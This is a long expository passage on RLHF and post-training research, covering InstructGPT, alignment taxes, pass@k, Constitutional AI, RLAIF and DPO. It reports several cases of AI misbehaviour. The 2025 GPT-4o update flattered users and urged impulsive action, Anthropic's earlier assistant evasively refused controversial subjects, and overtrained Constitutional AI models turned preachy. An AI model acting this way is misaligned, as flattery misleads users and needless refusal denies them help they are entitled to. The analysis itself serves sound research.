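Here R is the usual reward with its penalty, which now keeps the model close to the instruction-tuned version from which RLHF started, and z is a passage of pretraining text. The value of log π(z) is higher when the model predicts that passage well. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote in training. The method is called PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and an abbreviation for the pretraining mix.

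PPO-ptx recovered most of the performance lost to RLHF (last column of the table), and on two tests the model scored well above GPT-3. Raters liked the answers about as much as before. Strengthening the penalty, a simpler solution, didn't work. On the smallest model, raising the penalty's strength (β) to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward.

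The repair was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT only 15.2. RLHF probably wasn't the main reason for the drop, since the model with instruction tuning alone scored 15.8. When the team doubled the length of RLHF training for the smallest model, its scores on DROP and SQuAD started out above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them, even with the pretraining text.

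### From preferences to compute

Davidson and colleagues converted these results into compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match a technique's improvement. Measured by rater preference, they estimated CEGs of over 30 for instruction tuning, over 130 for RLHF and over 3,900 for the two combined.

The first two numbers come from the sizes of the models. All versions of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. The largest model is about 29 times the size of the middle one and 135 times the size of the smallest. Instruction tuning improved ratings by more than the 29-fold increase in size did, and RLHF then improved them by more than the 135-fold increase did. The true values could be higher, because OpenAI had no larger model to compare.

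The figure of 3,900 is the product of 30 and 130, and no comparison in the study covers such a range. Taken literally, it means that a prompted GPT-3 would need more than 5 trillion parameters to match the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Overlap between the two techniques is less of a problem here than usual, because RLHF's gain is measured on top of instruction tuning. But multiplying the two figures is valid only if instruction tuning would help a 175-billion-parameter model as much as it helped a smaller one, and the study had no larger model to check this against.

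OpenAI's win rates give reason to doubt that successive gains simply add up. The instruction-tuned model led the FLAN model by 0.86 points, and InstructGPT led the instruction-tuned model by 1.01. If these leads added up, InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78% of direct comparisons. Against the T0 model, the same calculation gives 88%, but InstructGPT won 79%.

The combined figure is also sensitive to small choices. A footnote in the paper by Davidson and colleagues multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520. The 4 is apparently left over from an earlier estimate for instruction tuning. It probably came from comparing the two smaller models, since 6 billion parameters is between four and five times 1.3 billion.

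Prompting shows the problem most clearly. According to the same analysis, the two researchers' opening text improved GPT-3's ratings more than a 130-fold increase in size did. If CEGs multiply, prompting, instruction tuning and RLHF together are equivalent to multiplying compute by more than 500,000. It is hard to believe that two hours of writing were as valuable as a 130-fold increase in pretraining. A better explanation is that size did little for the ratings of an untuned model. A larger base model is still likely to continue the customer's request instead of answering it, and raters will mark it down for that regardless of its knowledge.

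The same problem affects the estimates for standard tests. Davidson and colleagues found a CEG of over 130 on three of them: TruthfulQA and two sets of texts to summarise. The smallest InstructGPT model beat the largest GPT-3 on all three, but GPT-3 hardly improved with size on any of them. Its summary score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 0.182 for the smallest model, 0.197 for the middle one and 0.196 for the largest. Ouyang and colleagues also report identical scores for the two sets of summaries, to three decimal places, for all twelve models. This looks like a copying error, so the three estimates may rest on results from only two tests.

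On TruthfulQA, whether tuning helped depends on what counts as a good answer. It helped if answers must be both true and informative. In OpenAI's automatic scoring, the smallest GPT-3 met that standard on 19% of questions, the largest GPT-3 on 25%, and the smallest InstructGPT on 28.5%. If answers only have to be true, the smallest GPT-3 scored 31%, already above the largest at 28%, and tuning lowered its score to 30%. Because the small tuned model still beats the large untuned one, the method would assign a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of over 130 to training that made the model slightly worse on this measure.

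On many other language tests, Davidson and colleagues found no gain at all. The contrast with 3,900 comes partly from the choice of measure. RLHF trained the models on the contractors' preferences, and the test then measured how well they satisfied those preferences. Pretraining teaches models to predict ordinary text and improves ratings only as a side effect. A test of text prediction would favour pretraining, and the InstructGPT team found that their models often got worse at predicting such text during RLHF when they mixed in too little pretraining text.

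The gain in preference is still real. If customers want what the contractors wanted, training a model directly for those preferences should be the better way to build a product. But the figure of 3,900 is an extrapolation from preference ratings, not a measure of general capability. The defensible claim is the original one, that for prompts like those of OpenAI's customers in 2022, tuning improved ratings more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

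### Whether people prefer what helps them

The value of that claim depends on whether raters prefer useful answers, and InstructGPT already gave some cause for doubt. Its answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that the result was impossible to predict accurately, followed by several possibilities, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this kind of hedging by telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows, which trained the reward model to favour answers that sounded humble.

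Length has a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews the evidence, reports that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference data, and that RLHF greatly amplifies this slight initial bias. When researchers correct public rankings for length, many models change places. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length, positive tone and politeness each had limited influence. These findings are compatible, because training can exaggerate a weak preference until it dominates a model's style. OpenAI instructed its contractors to mark down long or rambling answers, which may have limited the problem, but the InstructGPT paper gives no win rates corrected for length.

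Reward models have biases too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them on pairs of answers in which one was a vaguer, longer, more flattering or more jargon-heavy version of the other. Reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, which they favoured much more than people did. Language models acting as judges also favoured vague and flattering answers more than people did. Win rates from such judges therefore probably overstate the benefit of preference training by more than the human ratings in the InstructGPT study do.

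Flattery is harder to correct for, because people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, although the flattery had worse effects on how they saw and handled their situation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

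*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports user studies in which people were less satisfied with an assistant designed to be objective than with an ordinary one (average ratings of 3.76 and 4.41) and trusted it less. But they did not rate two deliberately flattering versions significantly differently from the ordinary assistant, so ordinary assistants may already be about as agreeable as people want.

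Public rankings add a commercial incentive to these biases. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena as unreliable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Companies with closed models also received more data from the site, which helped them tune their models to its voters. The later paper concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user and are a poor guide to performance on long and demanding work. This is a fair warning about small differences between models, but it is too strong as a general verdict because ratings on Chatbot Arena do rise with general capability.

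Style also contributes to an answer's usefulness, so a correction that removed every effect of style from the ratings would remove some real value. Lambert describes preference training as mostly about style, with a smaller gain in capabilities, and argues that how a model presents information is crucial to how well people learn from it. He also notes that many papers after ChatGPT tried to replace RLHF with a limited amount of instruction tuning, but that later work has repeatedly shown preference training is hard to do without.

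An update to GPT-4o in 2025 showed how much user approval can differ from usefulness. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its usual evaluations and small-scale user tests had not revealed the problem. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some experts had raised concerns about the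 model's manner, but OpenAI went ahead because the test results were positive.

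## Human feedback and benchmark scores: loss, no change or gain

RLHF made people prefer InstructGPT's answers but lowered its scores on several tests with an answer key. In four other studies from 2022 to 2024, RLHF's effect on such scores ranged from severe losses to modest gains. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used different model sizes, prompting methods and baselines.

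### Four studies from 2022 to 2024

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic's language models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for help with everyday tasks and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which was used to train the reward model to give such responses lower scores. The team then averaged the models' scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language.

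Bai and colleagues report severe "alignment taxes" in the small models, meaning that alignment training lowered their scores. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the average score rose when the prompt contained only the question (a zero-shot prompt) and stayed the same when it also contained a few worked examples (a few-shot prompt). The large RLHF models beat their base versions on every test except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. The team's answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

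Coding scores followed the same pattern, falling in small models and rising in large ones. The team took models with extra training on Python code, gave them the usual RLHF, which involved almost no code, and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The gains in the large models were modest, and a base code model with a couple of code examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model. Buggy code in the prompt usually makes a model's own code worse, and the RLHF models did no better on such prompts than the models they had started from.

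A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining. The comparison left out written answers, because OpenAI's way of prompting for them probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

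Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did. The quantitative section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the mathematics section of the SAT fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Most of this is probably noise, because the changes amount to four of the 40 GRE questions and three of the 58 SAT questions. On a 40-question test, two equally good models could easily score ten percentage points apart.

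OpenAI's average gives every exam the same weight, whether it has 25 questions or 1,080. Weighting every question equally instead hardly changes the overall result, since the RLHF model got about 7 fewer right out of some 3,300. It lost about 34 questions on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, the exam with 1,080 questions, where the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, but gained about 27 on the other exams together.

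In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) found that the released GPT-4 did worse than its base model on medical questions. The team, four researchers from Microsoft and one from OpenAI, compared the two models on 14 sets of questions and reported an advantage of 3–5% for the base model. The base model scored higher in 34 of 36 comparisons, tied one and lost one. On practice material for the US medical licensing exam, its average lead was about 1.5 points with five worked examples in the prompt and 4.1 points with none.

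These losses are small compared with the gains from one model generation to the next. On one set of licensing questions, GPT-3.5 scored 53.6% and the released GPT-4 scored 86.7%.

The fourth study, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024), found clear losses in a small model. The researchers instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and then trained it on Anthropic's preference data. They mostly used a simpler method than standard reinforcement learning. In each of many rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model learned to imitate it. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Common-sense scores rose and then fell, within a range of one or two percentage points.

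### Averaging the weights

Lin and colleagues found a cheap way to recover some of the loss. They took the model from before RLHF and the model from after it, and averaged each pair of corresponding parameters, also called weights:

new weight = (1 − w) × weight before RLHF + w × weight after RLHF

The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the change from RLHF to keep. The method needs no further training, so a developer can try many values of w after a single RLHF run. Lin and colleagues compared it with stopping RLHF early, with several penalties for drifting from the starting model, and with a technique that restricts which changes training can make. All of these reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. At almost any level of reward, averaging preserved more of the test scores than the alternatives.

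In the paper's 2023 version, Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, which was to mix pretraining text into RLHF. Averaging did better on two of the three groups of tests, even though the mix contained four times as much pretraining text as preference data. That text was only about 0.03% of what the model had seen in pretraining, so it may have included too few examples of some skills. Averaging was also much more effective than the usual penalty in the reward, which fits OpenAI's failure to repair InstructGPT by strengthening that penalty.

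The proposed explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features of a text. An averaged model can draw on both sets, so it is less likely to fail when one feature misleads it. The mathematics behind this covers only a very simplified model, but one prediction held up in OpenLLaMA. Averaging only the lowest layers, which handle basic features that many tasks share, improved both the reward and the reading scores.

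Lin and colleagues then chose separate proportions for the lower, middle and upper layers and applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, an open model whose developers had used DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The method reduced the tax without eliminating it. The size of any measured tax therefore depends partly on how much effort the developer put into avoiding it, so a figure from one training run is weak evidence of how much loss is unavoidable with RLHF.

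### What explains the differences

The table sets the results side by side.

| Study | Model | Baseline | Prompt | Change after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Small Anthropic models | Base model | Zero-shot | Large loss |
| Bai and colleagues | 13 and 52 billion parameters | Base model | Zero-shot | Gain |
| Bai and colleagues | 13 and 52 billion parameters | Base model | Few-shot | None |
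| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Base model | Few-shot, with written reasoning | +0.3 points on average |
| Nori and colleagues | GPT-4 | Base model | Zero-shot and few-shot, one-letter answers | Loss of 3–5% in medicine |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned model | Standard language tests | Loss in reading and translation |

Model size explains much of the difference between these results. Both studies with small models found clear losses, and Bai and colleagues point to earlier evidence that larger models forget much less when trained on something new. Their own comparison may exaggerate the effect of size, though. The crowdworkers had judged conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were trained on judgments of text unlike their own.

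InstructGPT lost points on benchmarks at 175 billion parameters, so training on human feedback can lower a large model's scores too. Its training differed from Anthropic's in several ways. OpenAI used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters, while Anthropic's had up to 52 billion. In Anthropic's experiments, larger reward models were more robust, meaning that the improvements they measured were more likely to show up in the scores of a second reward model trained on different data. OpenAI also instruction-tuned its models before RLHF, and Anthropic did not. Neither company varied these choices one at a time, so their results don't show which ones mattered.

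RLHF improved the scores of Anthropic's large models on zero-shot tests but not on few-shot tests, where the prompt includes worked examples. Those examples show a base model what kind of text should come next. RLHF seems to have given the models the same information in advance, so it helped only when the prompt had no examples.

The medical results are consistent with this, even though the base GPT-4 had its biggest lead on licensing questions when there were no examples. The prompt used by Nori and colleagues introduced the text as multiple-choice questions with answers, listed the options and stopped just before the letter of the answer. A software setting then made the model choose one of the valid letters, so the base model didn't have to guess the format. A bare letter may have been a less natural response for the released model, which had been trained to converse, and examples helped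 it more. On the second part of the licensing self-assessment, five examples raised its score from 84.8% to 89.5%, and the base model's only from 90.6% to 91.5%.

Answer format matters in other ways too. Bai and colleagues listed the answer choices in their multiple-choice questions and found that this tended to help large models and hurt small ones, which probably made the difference between sizes look larger. The clearest losses also tend to come from tests that require exact wording, such as translation, trivia and short answers copied from a passage. RLHF rewards helpful replies to people, and a model trained this way can give a correct answer in wording that loses marks. Bai and colleagues expected rigid tests to become less reliable for this reason. When they asked their models to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a", the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others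 to use a gendered word, so a test of gender bias based on such words would have measured mostly noise.

It seems likely that post-training slightly reduced GPT-4's performance in medicine, because format alone probably doesn't account for the loss. OpenAI let GPT-4 write out an explanation before each exam answer, and the score on its large medical exam still fell by 3.2 points. Nori and colleagues found that asking the released model to reason step by step on licensing questions did not help either. They suspect the tuning for safety and instruction-following, but they had only the first and last versions of the model and could not separate the effect of RLHF from that of training it to refuse dangerous requests.

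RLHF moved the multiple-choice test scores of large models from this period by a few points at most, in either direction. It had a much larger effect on how much people preferred the models' answers. These results don't support the idea that human feedback made models much more knowledgeable, or the early fear that it would make large models much less capable. The results are historical, because developers now follow preference training with reinforcement learning aimed directly at mathematics and code, or replace it with that, and the gains there are far larger.

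### Whether post-training creates ability or elicits it

A higher test score after post-training can reflect a new ability or the elicitation of an old one. Researchers try to distinguish the two by giving a model several attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems that it solves on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that problem:

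pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@16, it has mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If pass@16 also rises, the model may have learned to solve new problems.

Pass@1 and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. If a model solves one of a test's two problems 40% of the time and the other 20% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is about 99%. If training then makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@16 falls to 50% because extra attempts no longer help.

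Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give a clear example of elicitation. They tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K word problems. Every version, including the base model, solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the base model solved 56%, while the Think version, trained to write out its reasoning, solved 93%. Some of the base model's successes may have been lucky, but it could evidently do most of this mathematics before post-training.

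The gain in Anthropic's early coding result was probably elicitation too. After RLHF, the 52-billion-parameter code model solved more HumanEval problems at every number of attempts the team tried, from 1 to 100. But a prompt with a few examples improved the base code model slightly more than RLHF did, at least in the team's main comparison. A higher pass@k therefore doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability, since the original model may have misunderstood the task on most of its attempts.

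In 2025, researchers disputed whether reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gives models new skills. Yue and colleagues argued that it mainly sharpens patterns the base model already prefers, because base models matched or beat the trained ones when both got many attempts. Yuan and colleagues argued that it combines existing skills into new ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) review this dispute in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* and test the question with chess, where a computer can check every move and useful models are small enough to train many times. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them on examples in which the model lays out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train models of four of these sizes on chess puzzles, rewarding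 a model only if every move in its solution was correct.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in all the runs. It also raised pass@16 in the smallest of the four models (20 million parameters), but in the larger ones pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. For these models, extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning.

The changes in individual moves explain the mixed result. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which is closer to discovery, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. Both sides of the 2025 dispute were therefore partly right, and which looks right depends on how hard the problems are for the model.

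Shen and colleagues also found a formula that connects the two stages of training. It predicts the score (pass@1) after reinforcement learning:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts moves in games it has not seen. The function f gives the score at C₀ and is higher when L is lower. The function g gives the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C. It grows with the amount of pretraining data, T, and less strongly with the number of parameters, N. The formula applies only while the score is well below its ceiling.

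Pretraining loss correlated very closely with the later score, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text. They also worked out how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, because extra pretraining helped less and less.

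The same reinforcement learning adds more points to a well-pretrained model than to a weak one, which makes it harder to divide credit between pretraining and post-training. The study applies to RLHF only by analogy, because its rewards came from correct solutions and not from human preferences.

A much broader comparison suggests that the answer also depends on the subject. Zhang and colleagues found that base models came close to the best post-trained scores in knowledge but fell far below them in hard mathematics. They also estimated how the best scores for a 13-billion-parameter model changed between 2022 and 2026. On the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, the estimate rose from 3% to 94%. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. It seems that post-training can greatly improve a model's mathematics but cannot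 supply many facts that a small model failed to learn in pretraining. The figures don't isolate the effect of post-training, though, because the newer models also had better base models, and some of their developers had probably included more mathematics in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more pretraining compute often scored lower than those with less. The best post-trained scores rose much more steadily with compute. One would expect this if tests of base models often miss abilities that post-training later brings out.

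*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared what six open base models and their post-trained versions represent internally with what they answer. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity, and checked whether the model's own answers agreed with them. In one task, the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′, a standard measure of how well a judge tells two things apart, by 0.34. On this scale, 0 means guessing and 1 means picking the AI text out of a pair about 76% of the time.

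Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, in which the models judged whether statements, including negated ones, were true. The probes could detect the truth almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

The base model already had the information needed for both tasks, and post-training changed how the model used it to answer. A test score can therefore rise or fall while the model's knowledge stays much the same, which would help to explain why the older studies of RLHF disagreed. A small amount of data can be enough to determine whether the score rises or falls. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a fine-tuning set, the model's judgments of authorship improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages.

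In the two models for which Laubrock had versions from every stage, the change happened during instruction tuning, before any preference training. The GPT-4 studies compared only the base model with the finished one, so some of the gains and losses they attribute to RLHF may also come from instruction tuning.

### Costs that benchmark averages miss

An average score measures how often a model is right, but not whether its confidence is justified. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a sample of MMLU questions, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse, although its average exam score barely changed. This loss could matter more than a few points of accuracy to a user who has to decide when to check an answer.

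A better base model can more than offset the damage RLHF does to calibration. Nori and colleagues measured the calibration of the released GPT-4, after RLHF, on medical licensing questions. GPT-4 was correct on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

Newer models show a related problem. Laubrock told models how common AI-written texts were in a collection, which should shift their judgments by a known amount. Base models adjusted too little and most post-trained models adjusted too much, so post-training did not simply make the models ignore evidence about probabilities.

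Post-training also makes a model's answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues had 13 versions of Olmo 3 write 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3's developers trained the two main versions, Think and Instruct, in the same three stages but on different data. Other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

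| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Preference training (DPO), the stage closest to RLHF, therefore reduced diversity by either 4 or 23 points, depending on the training that came before it. The Think version had already lost most of its diversity by imitating the reasoning of only two other models, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Its 38-point loss does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, however, because its developers started from the instruction-tuned Think model, and the broader data restored some of the diversity that model had lost.

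Some of this loss of diversity is desirable, since a model that stops giving wrong answers will also give fewer different ones. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from the model making fewer errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% remained, so the correct answers had become more alike.

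The trade-off is sharpest in creative writing. A language model judged stories from the finished Think and Instruct models better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the base model's 16 stories for a prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, while the finished models' stories were as varied as only about 2.6. Their wording remained varied, but their content converged. The finished models are therefore better for getting one good story, but may not be for getting many different ideas. On questions about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Stopping the Think model from writing out its reasoning did not restore that diversity on these questions or in most other tasks, and made it much less accurate on hard problems.

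## Feedback written by AI models

Human feedback is expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgment in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgment from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A developer that changes its goals also has to collect new judgments. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first large, documented attempt to give part of this work to a language model. Anthropic developed it for safety, but other developers soon used AI feedback mainly to make models more useful.

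### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out whether AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems. They expected this help to become necessary as models reached or passed human ability. They also wanted to fix a problem with Anthropic's earlier assistant, which often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

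The method begins with a model that has had RLHF for helpfulness only, and which therefore tends to go along with harmful requests. The first stage turns its bad answers into good examples:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. An instruction based on a written principle tells the model to criticise its own answer, for instance by listing the ways in which it is dangerous or illegal.
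3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the faults.
4. The criticism and revision repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. A fresh base model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

Anthropic ran four rounds of revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, three-quarters of which a model had written.

In the second stage, a model replaces people as the judge of harm. The newly trained assistant writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model reads both answers and one of the principles, then picks the less harmful answer. Anthropic recorded each choice as a probability to capture uncertainty, which worked much better than recording only which answer was picked. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

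The principles replaced only the human labels for harm. People still supplied all of the about 135,000 judgments of helpfulness, and the model that wrote the first answers had also been trained on human feedback. The experiment could therefore show whether AI feedback makes an assistant safer without making it less useful, but not whether it makes an assistant more useful.

Crowdworkers compared versions of the models about 18,000 times. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with Constitutional AI were less harmful than those trained on human feedback alone, and they almost never dodged a question. But too much training made them preachy. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version rejected the idea and then told the user at some length that they had worth as a person.

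The comparison with human feedback was not quite fair. For the new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. Anthropic had trained the older type of model on human judgments collected before this change, so that model was trained for one goal and tested on another. The results therefore don't show that a language model judges harm better than people do. The principles did make the goal quicker to change, since rewriting a sentence takes less time than collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

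Bai and colleagues also checked whether the model's self-criticism was necessary. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they criticised the answer first. In large models, criticising first made no noticeable difference, and the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. The instruction to rewrite the answer seems to account for most of the improvement.

### AI against human feedback

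Constitutional AI combined human and AI labels, so it did not test one against the other. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, using the same pairs of answers. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2. They gave the labelling model every pair in both orders, because an answer's position tends to affect a language model's choice. Human raters judged the resulting models' outputs.

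| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to instruction tuning only | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to instruction tuning only | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. In a separate test, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either.

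The AI and human labels were also similar. On summaries, PaLM 2 agreed with the human choice 78% of the time, while human labellers agreed with one another 73–77% of the time on similar data. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The tasks were short, the model was small, and the measure was preference, so the results are weak evidence about mathematics or code. On another set of preference data, from Stanford, neither kind of feedback brought a meaningful improvement after the team corrected for answer length. Lambert describes more mixed results in later work. On broader tests that include reasoning, the best approach is to have people label the difficult cases and a model label the rest. As a rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Noise tends to average out over a large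 data set, but with a consistent bias the model learns the same mistake repeatedly. This may be one reason leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Preference training in Olmo 3

Current open models show more clearly what preference training adds to capabilities. Olmo 3 is the most useful case because the Allen Institute for AI published its data, intermediate versions and several ablations. The reasoning version, Think, learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from other models before its preference training with DPO (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

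For each of 200,000 prompts in the preference data, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth of the size, wrote the rejected one. No person or model compared the two answers, so the larger model's answer always counted as better, even if it was wrong.

The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate only the preferred answers, to test whether the pairs mattered. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks and three of the individual scores.

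| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of preferred answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after instruction tuning | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| The same, then imitation of preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
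| The same, then DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further imitation lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, with the largest loss on IFEval.

The two methods can have opposite effects on the same answers because they minimise different quantities. Imitation minimises −log π(y₁|x), which falls only as the model becomes likelier to write the preferred answer, y₁. DPO also uses the rejected answer, y₂, and minimises:

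−log σ( β [ log( π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, ρ is the model before this stage, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so the model can lower the loss by making the weak answer less likely, without making the strong answer more likely.

The idea of building pairs this way comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which demonstrated it on a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. The model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But when DPO trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs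 with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers and gone far beyond both.

In tests with Olmo 3, some scores stopped improving or fell once this training went beyond 75,000–100,000 pairs, so the developers tuned the amount of data.

A further ablation tested preference training together with reinforcement learning. The scores are again averages over ten benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

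| | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| With 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 74.1 |

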